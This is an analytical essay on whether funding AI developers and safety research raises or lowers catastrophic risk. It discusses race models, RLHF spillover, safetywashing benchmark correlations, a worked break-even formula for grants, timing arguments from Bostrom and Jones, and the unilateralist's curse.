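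How much rivals know about each other also matters in the recent work. In a two-company model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, as Gan summarises it, hidden capabilities make it harder for the companies to keep to a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a delay before rivals can see a company's internal progress, since the systems that AI companies use internally are often ahead of the ones they sell. In Armstrong's model, knowing less made teams more careful, but these later models allow companies to agree on restraint, and companies can't check an agreement without seeing each other's progress. A grant for measuring and publishing AI capabilities could therefore intensify a race or help to end one, depending on whether any agreement is in prospect.

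Nobody has tested these models against the decisions of real companies, so their percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts. They are more useful for working out what funders should ask. A grant that creates a new competitor at the frontier is more worrying than one that makes an existing competitor more careful, and even more so if the newcomer intends to win customers or advertise how close it is to the leader.

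### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Some funders support only safety research to avoid contributing to the AI race. But part of that research also makes AI systems more powerful or more useful, an effect known as capability spillover.

The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a language model and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, as a first step towards supervising systems whose work people can't easily judge. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release in November 2022.

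Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers could not study how a basic alignment method fails until somebody had built one, and that more ambitious methods used the same parts. As for harm, he thought RLHF was not very important to AI companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed it anyway once it mattered commercially. He also expected safety researchers to have little accidental effect on the field's pace, because they were a small part of it and weren't trying to speed it up. His "wild guess" was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

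One critic replied in the comments that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, which had attracted much less attention. He thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success less to RLHF than to its ease of use, its design for conversation, and the fact that the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

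OpenAI had released two similar models, text-davinci-002, which it trained on highly rated answers without RLHF, and text-davinci-003, which it trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed only a modest difference. His critic pointed instead to Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot for its Bing search engine, whose behaviour in early 2023 the critic considered bad enough to make it commercially unviable. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, but this was an outsider's guess, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done a poor job. Average scores may also miss the rare embarrassing answers that worry a large company most. The critic had the stronger argument on that point, since comparisons on ordinary tasks are weak evidence of how a product behaves when users set out to provoke it.

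The two sides were closer than they first appeared. The critic put yearly AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was happy to accept that figure and guessed that it would bring general AI forward by a week or two. For the release of ChatGPT as a whole, he guessed one to four weeks, compared with the critic's 8 to 16. Only part of ChatGPT's effect is due to RLHF, and a smaller part to the researchers who worked on RLHF for safety reasons.

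Another commenter argued that either others would have invented RLHF anyway, in which case Christiano's work had made no difference, or they wouldn't have, in which case he was responsible for the speed-up and the work had done harm on balance. Christiano answered that most research makes a difference by doing something sooner and in a different way, and that one has to weigh a harmful effect against the benefits before calling the whole thing harmful. He was right about that, but the dilemma does expose an easy mistake, which is to discount the harm because "someone would have done it anyway" without discounting the benefit for the same reason. Funders can ask applicants to use the same counterfactual for both.

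Later developments partly support each side. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University published direct preference optimisation, which trains on the same human comparisons without the reinforcement learning step. This supports Christiano's view that other methods would have turned up. From 2024, developers got large improvements in mathematics and programming by using reinforcement learning with answers that a computer can check. That training rewards correct answers whether or not people like them, so human feedback was not the source of those gains. But experience with RLHF probably made it easier for companies to apply reinforcement learning to language models, though how much easier is hard to say.

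In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika propose that researchers test for spillover by measuring both how much a method improves a safety goal and whether it also improves general performance, such as accuracy at recognising images. A method that raises the safety score without changing general performance has clearly helped. If both rise, the effect on overall safety is uncertain, since a more capable system can avoid some accidents and cause worse ones. They show that some methods for detecting unusual inputs pass this test.

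Hendrycks and Mazeika said that training on users' preferences would predictably advance capabilities, because users prefer smarter models. They also rejected the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study future problems, since there was plenty of neglected safety work to do and the rest of the field would advance capabilities anyway. Christiano worried about the opposite mistake, a safety community that avoids everything useful and never learns how to build anything. Hendrycks and Mazeika's test doesn't settle the disagreement, because it measures what a model can do, while the complaint about RLHF was largely that it made existing abilities easier to sell. A method could leave every capability score unchanged and still attract billions in investment by making a product more pleasant to use.

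A funder who relies on published safety scores faces a further problem. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues collected the results of a few dozen language models on twelve tests of general ability, such as reasoning and mathematics. They combined each model's results into a single capability score, which captured about 70% of the variation between models. They then checked whether models with high capability scores also did well on safety benchmarks, standard tests meant to measure safety. A correlation of 100% would mean that the capability score and the safety benchmark rank the models in the same order, and −100% that they rank them in reverse.

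| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | −37.3% |
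| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to get round safeguards | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, tests of general ability correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. So QuALITY, ETHICS and the others at the top of the table rank models much as an ordinary capability test would. Ren and his co-authors conclude that around half of safety benchmarks largely measure capability, and that a company can therefore train a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

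These correlations show that capable models score well on many safety tests, but they don't show that safety research makes models more capable. A funder who pays for higher scores on TruthfulQA may fund capability instead, but only if the grantee raises the score by making the model generally better. The Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is useful for comparing two techniques on the same model. Across different models, however, it has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a purer measure of the same property.

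Ren and colleagues also suspect that grants encourage the problem. Researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when a grantmaker wants safety, and people tend to accept research as safety research because a well-known safety team produced it. A funder can guard against both by asking for the two measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, made on the same model before and after the change. Old correlations are a poor substitute, because the models Ren and colleagues studied all date from 2024 or earlier, and they recommend checking benchmarks again as training methods change.

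### People and ideas that leave

People funded by a grant gain training, a reputation and contacts with one another, and they take all of these with them when they leave the organisation.

Epoch AI is a research institute that measures trends in AI, such as the growth of computing power, and Open Philanthropy was one of its main funders. In April 2025 three of its former researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced a company called Mechanize. Its stated aim was to enable the automation of all work. It planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data that AI developers could use to train their models to do people's jobs. The founders had learned at Epoch which skills current models lacked, and a company that sells training for those skills needs to know this.

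Mechanize's founders thought full automation would make the world much richer and that bringing it closer was good, but a donor who had paid for Epoch's research to help society prepare for AI could reasonably have seen their leaving to start the company as a betrayal. Mechanize's effect on the pace of AI is hard to estimate, but it may be small, because other companies sell similar training environments and the large developers build their own. People who want to prepare for AI can also still use Epoch's published research.

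The other well-known case involves the Singularity Institute, which ran an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. Peter Thiel was among the institute's largest donors. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting the AI company DeepMind in London, both spoke at the 2010 summit. Hassabis has said in interviews that he went hoping to meet Thiel and, when he got a short conversation with him at a party at Thiel's house, talked about chess, which he knew Thiel played. This led to a proper meeting, and Thiel's venture fund became DeepMind's first major investor.

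The Singularity Institute's donors paid for the 2010 summit on the future of AI where Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, met one of the company's first investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI the following year, partly because they did not want Google to control the most powerful AI. The donors had unintentionally helped one frontier developer find funding, which gave others a reason to start a second. Hassabis might well have found another investor, but few people in 2010 would put money into general AI, and the summit was an unusually good place to meet someone who would.

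A funder has little control over what a project's staff go on to do. Employees are free to leave, and a rule against hiring ambitious people would ruin most research groups. But the funder can find out beforehand whether the staff share its view of the danger, since people who think faster AI is good usually say so. It can also consider who else would want what the project produces. Detailed knowledge of what AI systems still can't do is useful to people trying to improve them, and a conference that brings together people who fear superintelligence and people who want to build it will help both groups.

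### Safer work that loses money and credibility

A donor who gives to a risky project can't give the same money to a safe one. This is true of all giving, but it matters more here because very few people work on reducing the danger. If a project hires ten of the hundred researchers who could do useful safety work, those ten are unavailable for other projects, even if the donor has plenty of money.

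How much other safety work a funder's money displaces depends on the funder. Nvidia, which supplied most of Safe Superintelligence's money, would probably not have given it to a charity for safety research. But when a foundation has a fixed budget for reducing AI risk, every dollar it gives a frontier developer is unavailable for other grants in the same field. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came from such a budget.

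A funder's credibility can matter more than its money. When a foundation known for its concern about AI supports a developer, people who trust the foundation may decide the developer is a good place to work. Regulators may be less inclined to interfere, and others may feel that somebody is handling the problem. In *X-Risk Analysis*, Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the worry that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead companies to release systems earlier. They did not think this was the main problem in 2022, when many companies had no safety team, but they expected the risk to grow.

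The evidence for this route is mostly circumstantial, because nobody can observe the grants a foundation would otherwise have made or the jobs people would otherwise have taken. A funder can at least compare the project with the next-best use of the money and word its announcement so that readers don't take a grant for one purpose as approval of everything the organisation does.

### The case for one more careful team

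The people who found and fund cautious AI developers have a serious reply to most of this, based on the old argument that somebody will build superintelligence anyway. If so, a new team would speed up development very little but might make it much more cautious by building superintelligence first, showing others that they can develop AI safely without giving up too much, or giving cautious people a voice when governments write the rules.

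This argument could be right. A funder should take it more seriously now than in 2010, when DeepMind's founders had to search for anybody willing to invest. When an industry already spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year, one more grant can't speed it up much. But the argument depends on several claims being true, and they don't follow from one another.

The newcomer has to stay close to the leaders without making them hurry, which is hard if being careful takes time. Armstrong and colleagues did not model a team that takes full precautions whatever its rivals do, but their equations can include one. With four ordinary teams that don't know their capabilities, µ at 2 and enmity at 1, each team takes half of the possible precautions and the risk of disaster is 50%. If a perfectly careful fifth team joins them, it wins only about 4% of the time, because its precautions slow it down.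 Each of the other four now has a slightly smaller chance of winning, so they cut their precautions to about 48% of the maximum, and the risk stays at almost exactly 50%.

If the careful team replaces one of the four instead of joining them, the remaining three become more cautious and the risk falls to 36%. These numbers come from a very simple model, and friendlier rivals would cut fewer corners, but replacing a careless team is likely to be safer than adding a careful one in other settings too. A funder could therefore do more good by helping to reform or absorb an existing developer than by starting another.

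The team must also remain careful once it is in the race. In Armstrong's model, how careful a team is depends only on its competitive position, not on its character. That is too cynical about real people, but a company that needs customers and new investors will face the same pressure. Gan finds that when one company slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow down only part of the way. The company therefore gives up some of its chance of leading for much less safety than a common rule would bring. This result counts in favour of a careful team that uses its position to argue for such a rule, and against one that mainly offers its own restraint.

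A team's confidence in its own caution can give it a reason to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "Saviour's Trap", which arises when competitors differ in how likely their AI is to be misaligned. A team that believes its system would be safer than a rival's has an extra motive to finish first, and will give up some precautions to do so. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss research teams that justify racing ahead by claiming to have the purest motives. They doubt that any team could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field, and think that even a team that did might have reduced the risk more by putting the same resources into safety research.

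Finally, the funder has to be right about which team is careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. The industry's history supports this. DeepMind's founders took the danger seriously from the start, but OpenAI's founders did not trust DeepMind's owner to handle it, and people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 and Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each new company could claim to be another careful team, and together they make up a large part of the race.

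## Weighing success against failure

A careful newcomer can be safer than every one of its rivals and still leave the world in more danger, if its arrival makes the others hurry. A funder can compare the two effects with a short calculation. Suppose that somebody will build a superintelligence in any case, and that the project will exist only if the funder pays for it. The calculation needs four numbers:

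- f, the project's chance of being first to superintelligence
- p, the risk of catastrophe if the project is first
- o, the risk of catastrophe if a rival is first
- d, the amount by which the project's existence raises the rivals' risk

If the funder refuses, the total risk is o. If the funder pays, the project wins with probability f and brings a risk of p; otherwise a rival wins and brings a risk of o + d. The total is then f × p + (1 − f) × (o + d), which is smaller than o only if

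f(o − p) > (1 − f)d

The left side is the gain from having a safer winner. The right side is the harm from making rivals hurry and then losing to them.

In an invented example, f is 5%, the rivals' risk (o) is 20% and the project's risk (p) is 10%. If the project has no effect on its rivals, it cuts the total risk from 20% to 19.5%. The grant does harm if it raises the rivals' risk by more than about 0.53 percentage points (d). If p is really 15%, that threshold falls to about 0.26 points.

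If d is 0.3 points, the grant lowers the total risk to about 19.8% when p is 10%, but raises it to slightly over 20% when p is 15%. An error of five points in p can therefore turn a good grant into a bad one, and hardly anybody claims to know the risk from a superintelligence to within five points. The calculation is this sensitive because the project will probably lose. Its own safety matters in 5% of cases and its effect on rivals in the other 95%, so it has to be 19 points safer than they are to offset each point it adds to their risk.

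| Chance of being first (f) | Largest harmless d if p is 10% | Largest harmless d if p is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 points | 0.05 points |
| 5% | 0.53 points | 0.26 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 1.25 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 5 points |

A likely winner can disturb its rivals much more than an outsider can before it does net harm. But rivals also have more reason to fear a likely winner, so a funder shouldn't raise f without asking whether d rises with it. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the two sides of the formula nearly cancelled even for a perfectly careful fifth team. And if p were as high as the 90% that Karnofsky expected in 2012, a project that disturbed nobody would still do harm unless the same figure for its rivals were even higher.

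In the formula, d can be negative if the project shares safety methods that its rivals adopt, and the project then does good even when it loses. In the worked example, lowering the rivals' risk by 0.6 points would do more good than the project's chance of winning. The figure for o should describe the rivals that the project would beat. If it mostly takes the lead from careful rivals with a 12% risk, the largest harmless d falls from 0.53 points to about 0.11. The possibility that somebody else would have funded the project makes the grant matter less, but doesn't change whether it helps or hurts.

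Published models are just as sensitive to the assumed risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) considers an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of human extinction. In one version of his model, society does best to use the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1%, but should never switch it on if the risk is 2%. Jones says he made up both figures, and that both are certainly within the range of what might be true.

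### Mistakes that nobody can correct

So far the calculation has covered only a single choice made now, but the funder could also wait. Waiting keeps open a choice that a catastrophe would close for good. If a safe superintelligence is possible in 2035, it will probably still be possible in 2040. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

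Waiting for better information can reduce risk more than paying now. Suppose f is still 5%, o is 20% and d is 0.3 points, and the funder thinks p is equally likely to be 5% or 25%. The average is 15%, so paying now would slightly increase the total risk. If a year's wait would reveal the true figure, the funder could pay only if p was 5%. There is a 50% chance of that, and the grant would then cut the total risk by about 0.47 points. Otherwise the funder would make no grant and the risk would not change, so the average cut would be about 0.23 points. Even if the project's chance of winning fell to 3% during the wait, the average cut would still be about 0.08 points.

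However, waiting achieves nothing if the funder learns nothing from it or would make the same decision whatever it learned. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers, among other questions, how much tests could reveal. In one of its models, a newly built system's risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven figures from 1% to 99%. Researchers reduce that risk over time and test the system each time the risk has fallen by a fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. In this model, the best plan is to launch early if the tests keep going well and wait if they don't.

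Tests of this kind can identify a terrible system, but Bostrom points out that they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The worked example depends on that difference. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their decision based on the results.

A funder of malaria nets who misjudges one grant can study what happened and do better with the next. Funders can't rely on learning this way when a single failure could leave nobody alive.

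The applicant also knows more than the funder about p, and it has reasons to understate p and exaggerate o because its case rests on the gap between them. If an honest assessment would put p at 13% and o at 17%, and the applicant shifts each by only three points in its own favour, the true limit on d is 0.21 points, not the 0.53 that the applicant's figures imply. This can happen without anyone lying, because people who have chosen to build something dangerous usually believe they can do it safely.

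One partial defence is to work backwards to the break-even value of p. If f is 5%, o is 20% and d is 0.3 points, the grant helps only if p is below 14.3%. Funders can more easily judge whether they are confident that the risk is below 14.3% than estimate it from scratch, and doing so shows how much the decision depends on the applicant's word.

### Two heavy tails

Donors who favour long shots assume that a few projects do vastly more good than the rest. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme results are common enough to make up much of the total. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, argue that the usual reasons for expecting a heavy tail of successes are also reasons for expecting a heavy tail of harms.

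The good that a charity does depends on how many people it reaches, how much it changes for each of them and how long the change lasts. Multiplying many such factors gives mostly modest results and a few enormous ones. This explains how large a harm can become, but not how often harm occurs, because multiplying positive numbers never gives a negative one. Something else has to go wrong first, as it did in Bangladesh, where wells supplied water containing arsenic. Tens of millions of people used the wells for decades, which would have made them a great success had the water been safe, but instead multiplied the poisoning.

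Kokotajlo and Oprea also argue that someone who takes on a great task may crowd out a more capable person who would otherwise have done it, and that the loss can then be as large as the hoped-for gain. They accept that this may be the less likely outcome. The argument shows that a project does harm on average only if the person it displaces had a better chance of success, and often nobody else would have taken on the task. It applies better to AI, where developers compete for the same few safety researchers and a new company could weaken a more careful one by hiring its staff.

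One objection is that most failed projects do nothing, since changing the world is hard in either direction. People also tend to stop when they see that they are hurting someone, which probably makes harmful outcomes rarer where results appear quickly. This is less reassuring where the damage takes ten years to show, as arsenic poisoning did, or comes all at once.

The premise is also open to dispute. Brian Tomasik argues, in an essay on the Centre for Effective Altruism's reading list *Questions to consider*, that charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness. If he is right, charities with extremely good or extremely bad effects are rarer than donors suppose. His argument matters little for a superintelligence project, whose founders already claim that success would affect everyone alive. A system that could do so would need enormous power, and it would still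 have that power if it were misaligned.

The main lesson of *Counterproductive Altruism* for funders is that the best grant in a class is not a good guide to the value of the whole class. Kokotajlo and Oprea attribute the opposite view to the philosopher William MacAskill. Suppose that 99 grants each do one unit of good and the hundredth does 200 units of harm. Nearly every grant succeeded, but the funder would have done better to make none of them. By the same reasoning, a funder who helps stop a disastrous project, by turning it down and persuading others to do the same, may do more good than most grants could.

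### A tiny chance of saving everyone

Some donors reply that the stakes are so high that even a tiny chance of success justifies the gift. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a donation with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction saves 8,200 lives on average. If future generations are counted, the figure is far larger and a far smaller chance would be enough. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor whose $1,000 has perhaps a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of preventing extinction, yet could still do more good in expectation that way than if it went to a health charity.

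Critics call this reasoning Pascal's mugging. The name comes from a thought experiment that Yudkowsky described in 2007 and Bostrom later rewrote as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more than it contains. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, so the mugger raises the promised reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. Nearly everyone agrees that Pascal should keep his wallet, but philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong.

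Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, considers both sides naive. It is hard to find a rule that rejects small chances of preventing extinction without also rejecting seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. Ignoring tiny probabilities would also let funders of dangerous work overlook risks that add up. If a thousand funders each added a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, each could ignore its own share, although together they would raise the risk by one percentage point.

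Funders who believe the danger is substantial don't need the argument from future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this argument would have governments cut extinction risk even if people now alive had to make extreme sacrifices. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on catastrophes than governments do now. Similarly, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, and that most versions of his model justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations count for nothing.

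These figures support paying for work that reduces the risk, but they can't show that a particular project does. Suppose a donation has one chance in a million of preventing extinction and two chances in a million of causing it. On average, it causes a net loss of 8,200 lives. Assuming that more lives are at stake doesn't make the donation any better, because it multiplies the harm along with the benefit. Whether the donation does good on average depends on which of the two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody has a way to measure either. By contrast, seat belts occasionally trap a driver, but crash records show that they save many more people than they kill. Someone who gives on a tiny chance of success therefore needs stronger evidence than an ordinary donor that the gift will do more good than harm, but usually has weaker evidence.

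### What delay costs

Bostrom argues that waiting does great harm, which gives a cautious funder a reason not to refuse every project until the evidence improves. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to choose between a dangerous operation and a condition that will kill him if untreated.

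His simplest model includes only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 years. A gamble with a chance x of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below about 97% would be worth taking. The acceptable risk depends heavily on how many years people would gain. By the same arithmetic, 20 extra years would justify a risk of up to one in three.

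Few people would make such a bet with their own lives. Jones's 2023 model helps to explain why, and where the case for the gamble gets its strength. He compares different views of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A parameter, γ (gamma), measures this. When γ is about 1, each doubling of consumption adds about the same amount to wellbeing. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can break through. For each view, Jones calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth accepting:

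| γ | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI gives infinite consumption at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If wellbeing has an upper limit, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer life justifies a much larger risk, because the years better medicine would add can be weighed directly against the years extinction would take away. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends almost entirely on longer life, so a funder persuaded by it should also consider paying for research on ageing. Bostrom himself says that if medicine were about to slow ageing by 90% without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch.

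Comparing building superintelligence now with never building it also leaves out the choice funders more often face, whether to help bring it sooner. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, he finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Very fast progress on safety favours an early launch because a short wait is enough, and very slow progress does too because a long wait achieves little. He thinks the most useful time to pause is just after developers have a system capable of superhuman work and before they release it widely, because researchers can then study that system directly.

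His model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It assumes everyone has a one in 40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 205 million deaths a year. The figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The average person has about 40 years left, but most deaths come near the end of that time. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, waiting another year is worthwhile in his model only if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points. With the true number of deaths, a fall of about 0.6 points would be enough.

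That figure lets a funder add speed to the calculation. If success would stop all deaths immediately, which is a generous assumption, and only people now alive count, then bringing superintelligence forward by a year is worth about as much as cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points. In the worked example, a safer winner lowered the risk by only half a point, so a project that also saved ten months would double its value. But ten months of safety research would be lost too, and if a year of that research lowers the risk by more than 0.6 points, speeding up does more harm than good. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's paper and adds the option of pausing. In 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code that had hidden cases where a pause was the best choice.

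Counting future generations strengthens the case for patience, since a ten-year delay would harm them very little and extinction would prevent them from existing. Bostrom made this point in 2003. He set it aside in the new paper, and in the comments on a forum version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not defend looking only at people now alive as the correct approach overall. Jones finds that the effect depends on whether AI lengthens life. As he gives future people more weight, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI doesn't lengthen life, but can rise above 90% if AI halves the death rate, because future people would live longer too. However, Jones compares using the AI with never using it, so his result doesn't show that anybody should hurry.

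People also differ in how much they stand to gain from speed. On Bostrom's account, people who are old, ill or poor should want superintelligence earlier than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. But the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, argues against Bostrom in *Full speed ahead* and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom allows for such disagreement, since people who differ about how dangerous AI is will also differ about timing. Even so, a rich foundation's appetite for risk may be a poor guide to what the people its grants affect would want. Private interests can also favour more risk, however. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors would accept more.

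Paying to slow AI down also carries risks. Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause might come too early and discredit later warnings, or drive the work into secret military programmes. Computer chips might keep improving during the pause, making progress afterwards dangerously fast. A funder who refuses to back a developer and supports a campaign for a pause should apply the same calculation to that grant.

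Bostrom's argument is strongest against people who treat refusal as safe, but it is a much weaker reason to fund one more developer. His models have a single decision-maker who can move quickly and then pause, whereas a developer with a narrow lead over several rivals may not be able to pause without losing that lead.

### Harm caused and harm not prevented

Suppose a funder does all this and finds that the grant would slightly lower the total risk. Many people would still hesitate to make it, because they would have helped to cause any catastrophe that resulted from the project. If they refused and a rival's project caused the catastrophe instead, they would only have failed to prevent it.

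In the worked example, with p at 10% and d at 0.3 points, the project removes a 1% chance that a rival causes the catastrophe. It adds a 0.5% chance of causing one itself, and almost 0.3 percentage points more by making rivals hurry. The funder would be party to 0.79 points of new risk to remove one point of existing risk. Anyone who considers causing harm even 30% worse than failing to prevent it should refuse to fund the project.

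Greaves and her co-authors criticise people who are cautious about their own record. They distinguish wanting the world to be better from wanting to make a difference oneself, and argue that only the first is true benevolence. In one example, a coin flip determines whether the world is worth 10 units (heads) or 0 (tails) if the donor does nothing. One option adds 10 units either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Another adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or slightly more than 20. The second option gives the world better odds, because both are equally likely to leave it at 10 and the second otherwise leaves it slightly higher. But a donor who dislikes the thought of achieving nothing may still choose the first.

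The argument also applies to harm. In a hypothetical set of 100 equally likely futures, 20 end in catastrophe if nobody makes the grant. The grant prevents 10 of those catastrophes but causes 5 in futures that would have been safe, so everyone's risk falls from 20% to 15%. A funder that counts harm it causes three times as heavily as harm it prevents would refuse the grant, leaving billions of people in greater danger to avoid being responsible for harm itself. That is hard to defend if the funder's aim is to protect those people.

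Greaves and colleagues also argue that such caution is self-defeating when several people practise it. Suppose two donors can each choose between saving two lives for certain, with a small harmful side effect, and a gamble that saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two gambles will succeed. If both donors gamble, they save four lives between them. If both choose the certain option, they also save four lives but cause the harmful side effects. This argument applies less well to superintelligence because it relies on one gamble succeeding when the other fails, whereas if two projects could each kill everyone, one project's success would not make up for the other's failure.

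Greaves and her co-authors acknowledge that benevolence may not be all that counts. They mention the philosopher Bernard Williams's story of Jim, a traveller who can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them. Most philosophers think Jim should shoot, but many also think he has a weighty reason not to that doesn't depend on how many people survive. A funder of dangerous AI has a similar reason not to fund a project, because the people it endangers never agreed to it. This reason is weaker than Jim's, because the funder pays for work that other people choose to do and intends no harm to anyone. The reason is stronger for a public agency than for a private donor, because the agency acts in the name of the people it puts at risk.

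Some extra weight on harm caused therefore seems reasonable, but not enough to rule out a grant that would clearly make everyone safer. Much of funders' hesitation may also come from a different and sounder worry, that the applicant has understated p or that nobody has thought hard enough about d. The right response is to raise those estimates. A funder who has already raised them and then also doubles the weight on harm counts the same doubt twice.

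## Why the most optimistic funder decides, and rules that prevent it

Careful funders who study the same applicant will still disagree about how dangerous its project is. If any one of them can pay for the project alone, it goes ahead once the most optimistic funder agrees, however many others have refused. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even among people who all want only the common good and whose judgement is sound on average.

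One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Everyone else's restraint did not prevent this, because one landowner who judged the matter differently was enough to cause it.

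### Ten funders and one bad project

Bostrom and his co-authors model each funder's estimate of a project's value as the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the project does harm, and the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A funder pays if its own estimate comes out above zero, which happens only if it overrates the project by more than 1. The chance of that is 16%, so a single funder makes the right decision 84% of the time.

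With ten such funders, the chance that all of them correctly decline the project is 0.84^10, or about 18%, so there is an 82% chance that at least one funds it. In general, if each of N funders has a chance q of wrongly saying yes, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^N. For this project, that is 29% with two funders and about 50% with four.

Economists call this effect the winner's curse when it occurs in auctions. If several bidders guess what an oil field is worth, the highest bidder has probably guessed too high. A funder who agrees to pay for something that nine others have turned down is in a similar position. Suppose its own estimate is +1.5, and it learns that four equally competent funders put the project at −0.5 on average. Including its own estimate raises the average to −0.1, which is still negative, so the funder should drop the project.

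This works only if the other funders assessed the project. Many funders decline because the work falls outside their field or they have run out of money, and such refusals give no information about danger. A funder therefore has to find out why the others said no. Applicants have little reason to volunteer their refusals, so the funder may have to ask the other funders directly.

### Sharing information and sharing mistakes

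If all ten funders pooled their estimates and acted on the average, most of the errors would cancel, and the bad project would go ahead less than 0.1% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues would try this first but don't expect it to be enough. Funders may not know who else is considering the project, the relevant information may be dangerous to spread, and people often still disagree after hearing all the same facts.

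Pooling also can't remove a mistake that all the funders make. Funders who read the same proposal, consult the same few experts and believe the same optimistic forecast will tend to err in the same direction. The middle column of the table below assumes that half of the variance in their errors comes from such a common source.

| Who has to approve the project worth −1 | Separate errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
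|---|---|---|---|
| One funder, acting alone | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| At least one of ten | 82% | 54% | 16% |
| At least six of ten | 0.2% | 7.6% | 16% |

Shared errors make the curse milder, because ten funders who think alike give fewer than ten independent chances for someone to go wrong. But they reduce the benefit of a majority rule much more. Requiring a majority cuts the chance of funding the bad project to 0.2% if the funders judge independently, but only to 7.6% if half of the variance in their errors is shared. If they all copy one another, the vote achieves nothing. Funders should therefore write down their own estimates before they talk, and a panel gains more from adding a member with different sources than from adding one who agrees with the rest.

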